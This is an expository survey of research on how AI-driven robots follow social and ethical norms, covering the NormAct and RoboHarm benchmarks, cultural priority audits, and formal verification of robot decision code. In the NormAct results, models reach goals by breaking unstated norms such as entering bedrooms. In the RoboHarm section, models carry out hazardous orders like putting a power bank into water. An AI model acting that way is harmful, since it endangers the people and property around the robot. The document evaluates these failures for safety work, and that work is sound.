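In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice a norm that nobody has mentioned. They built 550 scenes in a simulator called TongSim, 50 for each of 11 everyday tasks. The norms concern public rules, etiquette, shared resources, privacy and ownership, and social relationships. In every scene, the robot can reach an ordinary goal by either following or breaking a norm. For example, it can get to a bin across the road by using the crosswalk or by walking straight through the traffic lanes. The researchers checked that the robot could reach the goal in each scene without breaking the norm.

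The model receives a goal, a list of available actions, such as taking an object or speaking to someone, a first-person picture, and a copy of that picture with every object numbered. It replies with a sequence of actions and a short explanation. The simulator carries out the actions and returns a new picture, and this repeats for up to three rounds. The score depends only on the actions, and a violation counts even if the robot reaches its goal.

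GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each planned for all 550 scenes under three conditions, which makes 1,650 trials per condition. The prompt contained no cue about norms, a general cue such as "Please follow traffic rules", or a specific cue such as an instruction to use the crosswalk. Another program assigned each failure to one of four causes, two of which appear in the last columns of this table:

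| Cue | Complied | Complied and reached the goal | Failed to identify the norm | Gave up the norm for the goal, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 20.3% | 47.3% | 6.8% |
| General | 43.9% | 34.5% | 32.8% | 18.0% |
| Specific | 63.8% | 50.6% | 12.5% | 21.9% |

Without a cue, the models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials. In 779 of the 1,650 trials, they reached it while breaking the norm, which was the most common outcome.

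The general cue didn't state the rule, so the models must already have known many of the norms they had ignored. The specific cue reduced the share of trials without compliance from 75.3% to 36.2%. Roughly half of the failures therefore came from not noticing the norm, and the rest remained even after the model had read the rule. Improving only the model's ability to notice norms would still leave a robot that broke many of them.

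The results for individual tasks help to explain why. Each figure below is the share of 150 trials in which the models complied:

| Task | No cue | General cue | Specific cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give way to someone | 38.0% | 90.0% | 97.0% |
| Ask for directions without interrupting a conversation | 68.7% | 74.0% | 92.7% |
| Stay out of someone's bedroom | 0.7% | 16.7% | 71.3% |
| Put a mop back after using it | 0.0% | 10.7% | 50.0% |
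| Wash a dish after eating | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42.7% |
| Wait in a queue | 9.3% | 35.3% | 32.0% |

The bedroom task is the most similar to the care-home case. Without a cue, the models complied with the norm in one of 150 trials. The norm is debatable here, because the robot is visiting a friend who has asked for help finding his ball, and many guests would take that as permission to look through an open door. A care-home resident who hasn't asked for anything has a much stronger claim to privacy.

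The duties to put back the mop and wash the dish arise after the robot has reached its goal. The trial ends when the model marks the task complete, so the model may just have stopped too early. Queueing requires finding the end of the line as well as knowing the rule.

Compliance alone is a misleading score in the directions task, because a robot can avoid interrupting anyone by speaking to nobody, but then it gets no directions. With the specific cue, compliance rose from 68.7% to 92.7%, but the share of trials in which the model both complied and reached the goal fell from 56.0% to 42.7%.

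Zhao and colleagues then gave Gemini 3 Pro three other kinds of help:

| Help given to Gemini 3 Pro | Complied | Complied and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five norms retrieved from a large collection | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| A cue generated from the picture by a small model | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| A written description of the relevant facts | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The specific rule | 70.4% | 59.6% |

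Access to NormBank, a collection of norms with more than 150,000 entries, made little difference. Describing the scene, for example that several people are already standing in line, worked almost as well as stating the rule. This suggests that the model had enough general knowledge but needed help to see which facts mattered.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The description for the bedroom task not only sets the scene but also tells the model to "consider whether you should enter". Nobody checked whether the retrieved norms were relevant, so the search may have returned the wrong ones.

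The small model, NormPredictor, identified the right norm in 67.3% of scenes. When it was given the picture, Gemini both complied and reached the goal in 46.0% of trials, but in only 16% in the bedroom task. When the researchers withheld the picture from NormPredictor, the overall share fell to 15.8%, so its cues must have drawn on what was in the scene.

Zhao and colleagues used only short, synthetic scenes and ran each configuration once. For four tasks, another language model helped score what the robot said, and it agreed with a human on 238 of 240 sampled outputs. The researchers also acknowledge that the norms aren't universal.

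### Working out which mug someone means

Abrams and colleagues used norms to test how models interpret orders, and most of these norms depend on the task. For example, someone who asks for a mug probably wants a clean one when serving drinks and a dirty one when clearing up after an event.

The researchers wrote 120 short scenes and asked 210 people which object the speaker meant. They kept the 51 scenes in which the object they expected got or tied for the most votes, and a program varied these scenes to produce 9,000 test cases. The program also rewrote each scene as a list of logical facts, to remove ambiguity from everything except the speaker's order.

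Even the strongest models applied the norms inconsistently, especially when a norm was unstated or conflicted with another. Their answers sometimes changed between nearly identical scenes.

The human answers make the test hard to interpret. In the 69 discarded scenes, people favoured an object that the researchers hadn't expected. In the 51 that remained, people often selected several objects, and only 31.1% to 64.7% of answers, depending on the norm, named the expected object alone. Agreement was lowest for a conflict in a library, where the robot was supposed to prioritise dirty items on the floor over books and other objects. A different answer from a model there may be just as reasonable as the expected one.

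Inconsistency is harder to excuse, because a care-home robot that brings a clean mug one day and a dirty one the next, given the same order in the same kitchen, is unreliable whichever mug is right. When people disagree about the right choice, the robot should probably ask.

### Whom a robot helps first

A robot with limited time also needs norms about whom to help first. In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) wrote nine dilemmas for robots in care, education and public services. In one, a therapy robot can help either three residents with dementia or one, and everyone risks severe distress. Others involve a child and a grandparent who both need comfort, or a chief executive and a homeless patient who both need rehabilitation.

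They gave the dilemmas to GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, using English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico. They used four prompt styles, with 100 repetitions of each, and collected 57,600 decisions.

Ng and Kasneci compared the models' choices with results from the Moral Machine Experiment, in which about 2.3 million people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. People in all four countries tended to favour larger groups, younger people and people of higher status, but to different degrees. On a scale from the weakest national preference (0) to the strongest (1), the United States scored 0.68 for sparing more people and Japan scored 0. The audit tested whether the models' choices ranked the countries in a similar order. A model that always helped the larger group would fail because it would treat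 every country alike.

The models often treated the countries alike when choosing between many people and few. Overall, they followed the national differences almost twice as well in Western languages as in Chinese and Japanese. Prompts with contrasting examples from different cultures improved the results most consistently, while prompts that only asked for reasoning sometimes made them worse.

It is unclear whether a robot should copy these preferences. Ng and Kasneci acknowledge that choices about who dies in a crash may be a poor guide to whom a robot should comfort first. A national preference for people of high status is also a bad reason to help an executive before a homeless patient. Ng and Kasneci treat the survey as a description of what people prefer, not a standard of what is right, and recommend combining such audits with limits based on rights.

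A care home should state the robot's priority, for example to help whoever is in the most distress. Otherwise the model will apply its own priority, which residents may not share. The audit used written dilemmas and models older than those in NormAct, so a home would also need to test the model it plans to use.

### Broad knowledge and unreliable use

Newer models than those in NormAct have controlled real robot arms, in a benchmark called RoboHarm that the organisation Robocurve published in September 2026. Popular AI (2026), in *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*, reports the results. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and MolmoAct2, an action model from the research institute Ai2, each received five hazardous instructions 20 times:

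| Model | Refused for safety reasons | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 of 100 | 34 of 100 |
| MolmoAct2 | 0 of 100 | 6 of 100 |

Fable refused every time it was told to stab a baby doll but never refused the other four tasks, which included putting a power bank into water and a screwdriver into a toaster. MolmoAct2 had no way to refuse in words and mostly failed because it lacked the ability to do the tasks.

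The doll is a poor test of moral judgement because stabbing it injures nobody. The power bank is a better test, and Fable completed that task in 8 of 20 trials and Astra in 14. Both models' training data presumably included the fact that water damages batteries, so this looks like another failure to apply general knowledge to a particular scene. RoboHarm used only five scenes with one wording each, and its records don't show whether every appliance was switched on, so the percentages may not apply to other tasks. They still show that a newer model doesn't reliably refuse a dangerous order.

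Hand-written norms cover only situations that somebody thought of in advance. A check on commands before they reach the motors could stop a robot from entering a bedroom every time it recognised the door and had no record of permission, but it wouldn't cover putting back the mop unless somebody had written a norm for that. A language model can suggest suitable behaviour for mops, queues and thousands of other things that no care home would list, but it may not do so when the robot needs it.

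The language model is best used where broad knowledge matters and mistakes do little harm. It can plan the task, describe facts that might make a norm apply, and generate questions for staff when its confidence is low. A separate check that the model can't override should enforce the few norms whose violation would do real harm. For physical hazards, Popular AI similarly recommends motion limits, emergency stops and authorisation checks that work independently of the model.

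NormAct's results suggest that such a check should recognise the context independently of the planning model. If the check relied on the model to identify bedrooms, a single missed bedroom could make both fail. Staff could instead mark the bedrooms on a map, which would be crude but wouldn't depend on the model to recognise whose room the robot was about to enter.

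## Testing and proving that norms govern the robot's choices

A score such as NormAct's counts what models did in scenes that somebody chose. When the code that selects actions is short and explicit, engineers can also prove things about it for every input it could receive. But the proof covers only that code, so a care home that wanted to judge its robot's bedroom norm would need several kinds of evidence:

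1. A precise statement of the property, such as "the robot never decides to enter a bedroom when it believes it has no permission".
2. A proof that the decision code has this property.
3. Separate tests of perception and prediction, such as how often the robot mistakes a television for a resident saying "come in".
4. Trials of the whole robot in situations its designers didn't choose.

### Deciding what to prove

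Dennis writes in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* that, once the people affected have approved a system's rules, one thing left to prove is that the code always picks the least bad option under those rules. She also recommends sanity checks, such as whether the system stays within legal limits whatever the rules recommend, and whether it chooses correctly in particular cases where people already know the right choice.

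Her example of a smart home that wouldn't evacuate people shows why the extra checks matter. The home assigns −1 to having the lights on, −1 to people leaving the house and +10 to people being safe. Being able to see is worth 0 or 2, depending on the context. The home follows the principle of double effect, so an action's consequences must add up to more than zero and the home may not intend any bad consequence.

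These values could block an evacuation at night in two ways. If seeing is worth 0, switching on the lights has a total value of −1, so the home leaves them off and nobody can find the way out. Even with the lights on, leaving the house counts as bad and is the means of making people safe, so the home may not intend it. Each value looks reasonable by itself. Checking that the home always tries to get people out of a fire would reveal the fault, which a proof that the code applies the values correctly would miss.

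### Trying every input

Model checking can establish such properties because it covers every possible run. In Dennis's simplest example, a program has beliefs about whether there is an obstacle and whether there is a path. The checker examines all four combinations and confirms that the program tries to stop in both cases with an obstacle.

The checker Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) runs a BDI agent until the agent receives information from outside, then tries one possible input and follows the consequences. It goes back and tries another until it has covered them all. With twenty yes-or-no beliefs, it would have more than a million combinations to try.

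Dennis and her collaborators used AJPF to check ETHAN, a program that chooses between emergency plans for an uncrewed aircraft. They tested its ranking method by trying every combination of ethical concerns that the plans might violate and checking that the program picked the least bad plan. They also tested whether the ranking gives a sensible answer in a case people understand, by varying which plans were available and checking that the aircraft landed on a road only if it had no field to land in.

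### A rescue on a 5-by-5 grid

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, applied AJPF to the consequence engine from the e-puck trials. A model checker needs a finite number of states, but a real arena has infinitely many possible positions, so they rebuilt the engine and put it in a simulated grid of 25 squares.

The hole is in the centre, and the robot and two humans start along one side. At each step, the robot can move to any square, and each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The engine removes every action that is worse for the humans than another, then every remaining action that is worse for the robot than another. The robot takes whichever action is left that brings it closest to its target.

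AJPF proved that the robot always reaches its target. It couldn't prove that no human ever falls into the hole, because in several situations a human does. In these situations, the hole lies between the robot and the human, so the robot can't reach the human in a straight line without falling in first.

Dennis and colleagues therefore had the program record when a human was in danger and when the robot had a safe path to that human. They could then prove a narrower property for each human: if the robot believes the human is in danger and believes it has a safe path to them, it never believes the human has fallen.

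Read strictly, the brackets in the printed formula limit the guarantee to runs in which the human is in danger and reachable at every step. But Dennis's later summary assumes only that whenever the human is in danger, the robot can find a safe path. These are different guarantees, so anyone relying on such a proof should check the formula as well as its explanation.

The property held for both humans, which is surprising because when both head for the hole at once, the robot should sometimes have to abandon one it could have reached. The starting layout prevented this. The robot can't tell that anyone is in danger until they have moved, so it always moved first to the same far corner, the safe square closest to its target. From there, whenever both humans were in danger, the hole blocked the way to human 2. The property covers only humans the robot can reach, so it remained true when human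 2 fell.

Dennis and colleagues then exported the model to PRISM, a checker that calculates probabilities. Human 1 never falls, and human 2 falls with probability 0.71875. Human 1 is safe because of the layout and the robot's fixed first move, not because the robot can protect people in general. The results would have been different if the robot had chosen at random among equally good first squares.

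Results on the grid also predicted the physical robot's performance poorly. On the grid, at least one human survives every run, and both survive in about 28%. The e-puck saved at least one stand-in in 58% of its runs and both in 9%. The robot's main fault, dithering between two rescues, couldn't occur on the grid, because a robot that crosses the arena in one move can't turn back halfway.

A further check tested the engine without a grid. The engine had to choose among four abstract actions, each of which could lead to any combination of four outcomes: the human falls, the robot falls, the human collides with something, and the robot collides with something. That gives 16 possibilities for each action and 65,536 for the four actions together. AJPF proved that the engine selects an action that drops a human into the hole only if all the other actions would do so too. This is better evidence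 about the engine because it doesn't depend on where anyone starts, but it assumes the predicted outcomes are correct.

### Checking a humanoid's decision code

Rebuilding a program for a checker creates a risk that the proof will apply only to the copy. Bremner and colleagues reduced this risk for their NAO robots with a tool that automatically translates the Python decision rules for AJPF. The result is still a model of the Python code, and they recommend developing a checker that works on Python directly.

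They expressed Asimov's laws as three properties of the robot's choice between tasks:

- **Human safety:** it doesn't choose a task if another would keep the human significantly safer.
- **Obedience:** if it chooses a task that does less to carry out an order, the alternative would put the human in more danger.
- **Self-protection:** if it chooses a task that is riskier for itself, the alternative would put the human in more danger or do less to carry out the order.

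The code satisfied all three, but the work grew very quickly with the number of tasks:

| Tasks compared | States | Time per property |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1,192 | 43–52 seconds |
| Three, with any input | No result | Stopped after a week |
| Three, with consistent inputs only | 1,708,076 | 64–76 hours |

The inconsistent inputs included impossible rankings, such as task 1 being safer than task 2, task 2 safer than task 3, and task 3 safer than task 1. No task is then best, so the robot chooses none. A check that the robot always eventually chooses a task therefore failed quickly. Once Bremner and colleagues excluded such rankings, the check succeeded.

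Real distances can't form a circle like that, and Bremner and colleagues give informal proofs in a supplement. But the proofs assume that no two tasks have exactly the same distance or time. If two tasks tied on every question, neither would count as best, and the robot would again choose nothing. Exact ties should be rare with measured distances, and a rule to take the first task on the list would prevent the problem.

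A bigger gap is that the model checking covered only three tasks. Bremner and colleagues consider three enough because the planner adds three tasks when a human is in danger. But the planner adds these to the tasks the controller has already proposed, and in the rescue experiments the robot compared five. The same rules probably work for five, but the model checking didn't show this.

### Right reasons and wrong facts

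Bremner and colleagues accept that nobody can prove a robot will always do the right thing in an unpredictable world, and aim instead to prove that it acts for the right reasons, given the information it has. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a human is walking to the safe table, the robot can satisfy all three properties while she walks to the dangerous one. In the care home, a robot that mistook the television for the resident could enter her bedroom without violating the property that engineers had proved.

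Testers need to know how accurate the robot's information is. Dennis and Fisher propose an architecture that separates gathering evidence from judging it. The controller sends its options to an ethical arbiter. Several evidential reasoners assess the options, each for one concern such as safety, privacy or dignity, and output their assessments in logical form. The arbiter applies the ethical rules to these assessments and returns its decision. Engineers can then verify the arbiter's judgement by model checking and measure each reasoner's accuracy separately.

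The reasoners would need very different methods. Simulation can predict a collision, but Dennis and Fisher doubt that it can show whether an action threatens someone's free will, or who in a family should hear a piece of medical news. In their example, a robot in a smoker's home might first have to find out whether the person knows the risks, then leave them to smoke. The robot would get that evidence from a conversation, but a robot about to intercept someone needs its evidence in a fraction of a second.

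Testing the parts separately can miss a mismatch between them. Suppose the privacy reasoner outputs "low risk" when a resident is dressed, and the arbiter treats "low risk" as a reason to enter. Both could pass their own tests, and the robot would still walk in on a resident who was dressed but crying.

*Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes a newer framework that accounts for the uncertainty of learned perception when verifying a whole system. Researchers have applied it to controllers for mobile robots and to a system that manages drivers' attention in partly automated cars. Perception errors can cause violations even when the decision code is perfect. If a robot wrongly believes it has permission at 1 in 100 unauthorised doors, and the errors are independent, it has about a 40% chance of at least one intrusion in 50 visits to such doors.

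### A verified stop for an inspection robot

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, combined proofs with tests on a physical robot, a four-wheeled AgileX Scout Mini intended for inspections at nuclear sites. A small BDI agent watches the laser scanner, separately from the navigation software. The requirement is that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. They proved this property:

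G (too_close → F stopped)

The formula is weaker than the requirement. It replaces "immediately" with "eventually" because AJPF can't represent explicit time limits. It also refers to the agent's beliefs about both facts rather than the facts themselves. The agent's only plan is to send the stop command and then add the belief that it has stopped, so the proof would hold even if the brakes had failed.

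Benjumea and colleagues covered part of this gap with another proof. A small program passes on the navigation software's speed commands unless the agent has requested a stop, in which case it sends a speed of zero. They modelled this program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that it always gives the stop request priority.

Benjumea and colleagues then tested the whole system, first in a simulated nuclear store. The agent intervened so often that they had to adjust the navigation settings, and it still had to intervene afterwards. In the laboratory, they moved cones and barrels from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving, and the robot stopped every time. These trials covered the sensor and the brakes, which the proofs left out. But the agent and the navigation software shared one laser scanner, so a scanner fault could have stopped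 both from detecting obstacles. The researchers also note that stopping isn't always safe, for instance when the robot is next to a hazard.

Calinescu and colleagues use a checker that does handle deadlines. In their example, engineers have accidentally designed the care robot to finish its current task before it responds to an emergency, and someone falls while it is fetching ingredients. The checker produces a step-by-step trace in which five clock ticks pass before the robot calls for help, which breaks the four-minute limit. Three of those ticks pass before the robot abandons the ingredients, so the engineers know what to change.

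Other recent work broadens what engineers can check. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) uses Petri nets, which are mathematical models of events and conditions, for ethical decisions based on risk. *Formal Raising* (2026) proposes applying ethical verification throughout an AI system's development, not only to a finished decision program.

Proofs made in advance are less useful if the robot later changes. Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, argues that they aren't enough for agents that learn, or for systems that other agents can join and leave. She proposes that agents also check their own behaviour as they run and take countermeasures if a required property doesn't hold. Bremner and colleagues suggest similarly monitoring the assumptions behind a proof, so that a robot can detect when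 it has entered a situation the proof didn't cover. Somebody still has to decide what to monitor, and a monitor may detect that the robot is intruding only after it has entered the room.

### What a small number of trials can support

The e-puck succeeded in 19 of 33 runs, or 58%. With so few runs, its long-run success rate could be quite different. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 73%, so the trials don't settle whether the robot succeeds more often than it fails.

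A perfect record is also weaker evidence than it looks. A robot that fails 10% of the time still has a 4% chance of getting through 30 runs without a failure (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). The table gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95% level, after a series of runs with no failures:

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
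| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For 30 runs or more, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. Even 1% may be too high for a care home, because at that rate a robot that made 50 bedroom visits a day would break the norm about every other day.

Bremner and colleagues describe a single trial for each NAO experiment. One trial is enough to show that the parts can work together, but it gives almost no indication of how often a rescue would succeed. A single failure can be much more informative, because it disproves a claim that the robot always complies.

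These figures also assume that the runs are independent and resemble the robot's future work. All 33 e-puck runs used two stand-ins and one hole, so another 3,000 such runs would narrow the interval but wouldn't show how the robot handles stairs or closed doors. Once a robot does well in its original tests, testing it in new situations is usually more useful than repeating the same tests.

People outside the design team should choose some of those situations and keep them secret until the test. Care staff could supply awkward cases from their shifts, such as a resident who says "come in" to somebody else. Some cases should be paired so that they differ only in whether the robot has permission to enter, because a robot that never enters a bedroom would otherwise get a perfect score.

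### Standards and military test programmes

Published standards give builders some help. Calinescu and colleagues cite BS 8611:2023, a British standard on the ethical design of robots, and IEEE 7000-2021, a process for addressing ethical concerns during design. Benjumea and colleagues point to IEEE 7009-2024, on fail-safe design for autonomous systems, and to a working group on how to intervene when such a system behaves abnormally. Calinescu and colleagues warn that general principles give engineers little guidance on applying them to a particular machine. A care home would still have to write its own bedroom property and decide how many failures it could accept.

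The most ambitious attempt to measure compliance is ASIMOV, a military programme separate from Google DeepMind's benchmark of the same name. DARPA (2024), the research agency of the US Department of Defense, awarded seven contracts under the programme to develop numerical measures of how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to handle it. The programme does not build weapons. Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, compares these measures to the readiness levels that engineers already use for new technology, and describes a 24-month programme in two phases.

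The contractors are building software that generates many variations of a scenario at increasing levels of difficulty. Duality AI (2025) announced in May that it was working with two of the teams and providing its simulation platform. Generating variations could address a weakness of Arkin's two simulated attacks, which is that his own group designed them. The software could produce thousands of versions that move the taxi, change the target's importance or add a second hospital, and testers could see where the governor's decision changed.

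T. J. Klausutis, the manager of DARPA's ASIMOV programme, said that DARPA didn't know whether the programme's goal was possible. A single score may not mean much either. DARPA's *ASIMOV* page describes adherence to the commander's intent as a key part of the work. A weapon could do well on that measure by reliably carrying out orders, including one it ought to refuse, so testers would need to report obedience and compliance with the laws of war separately.
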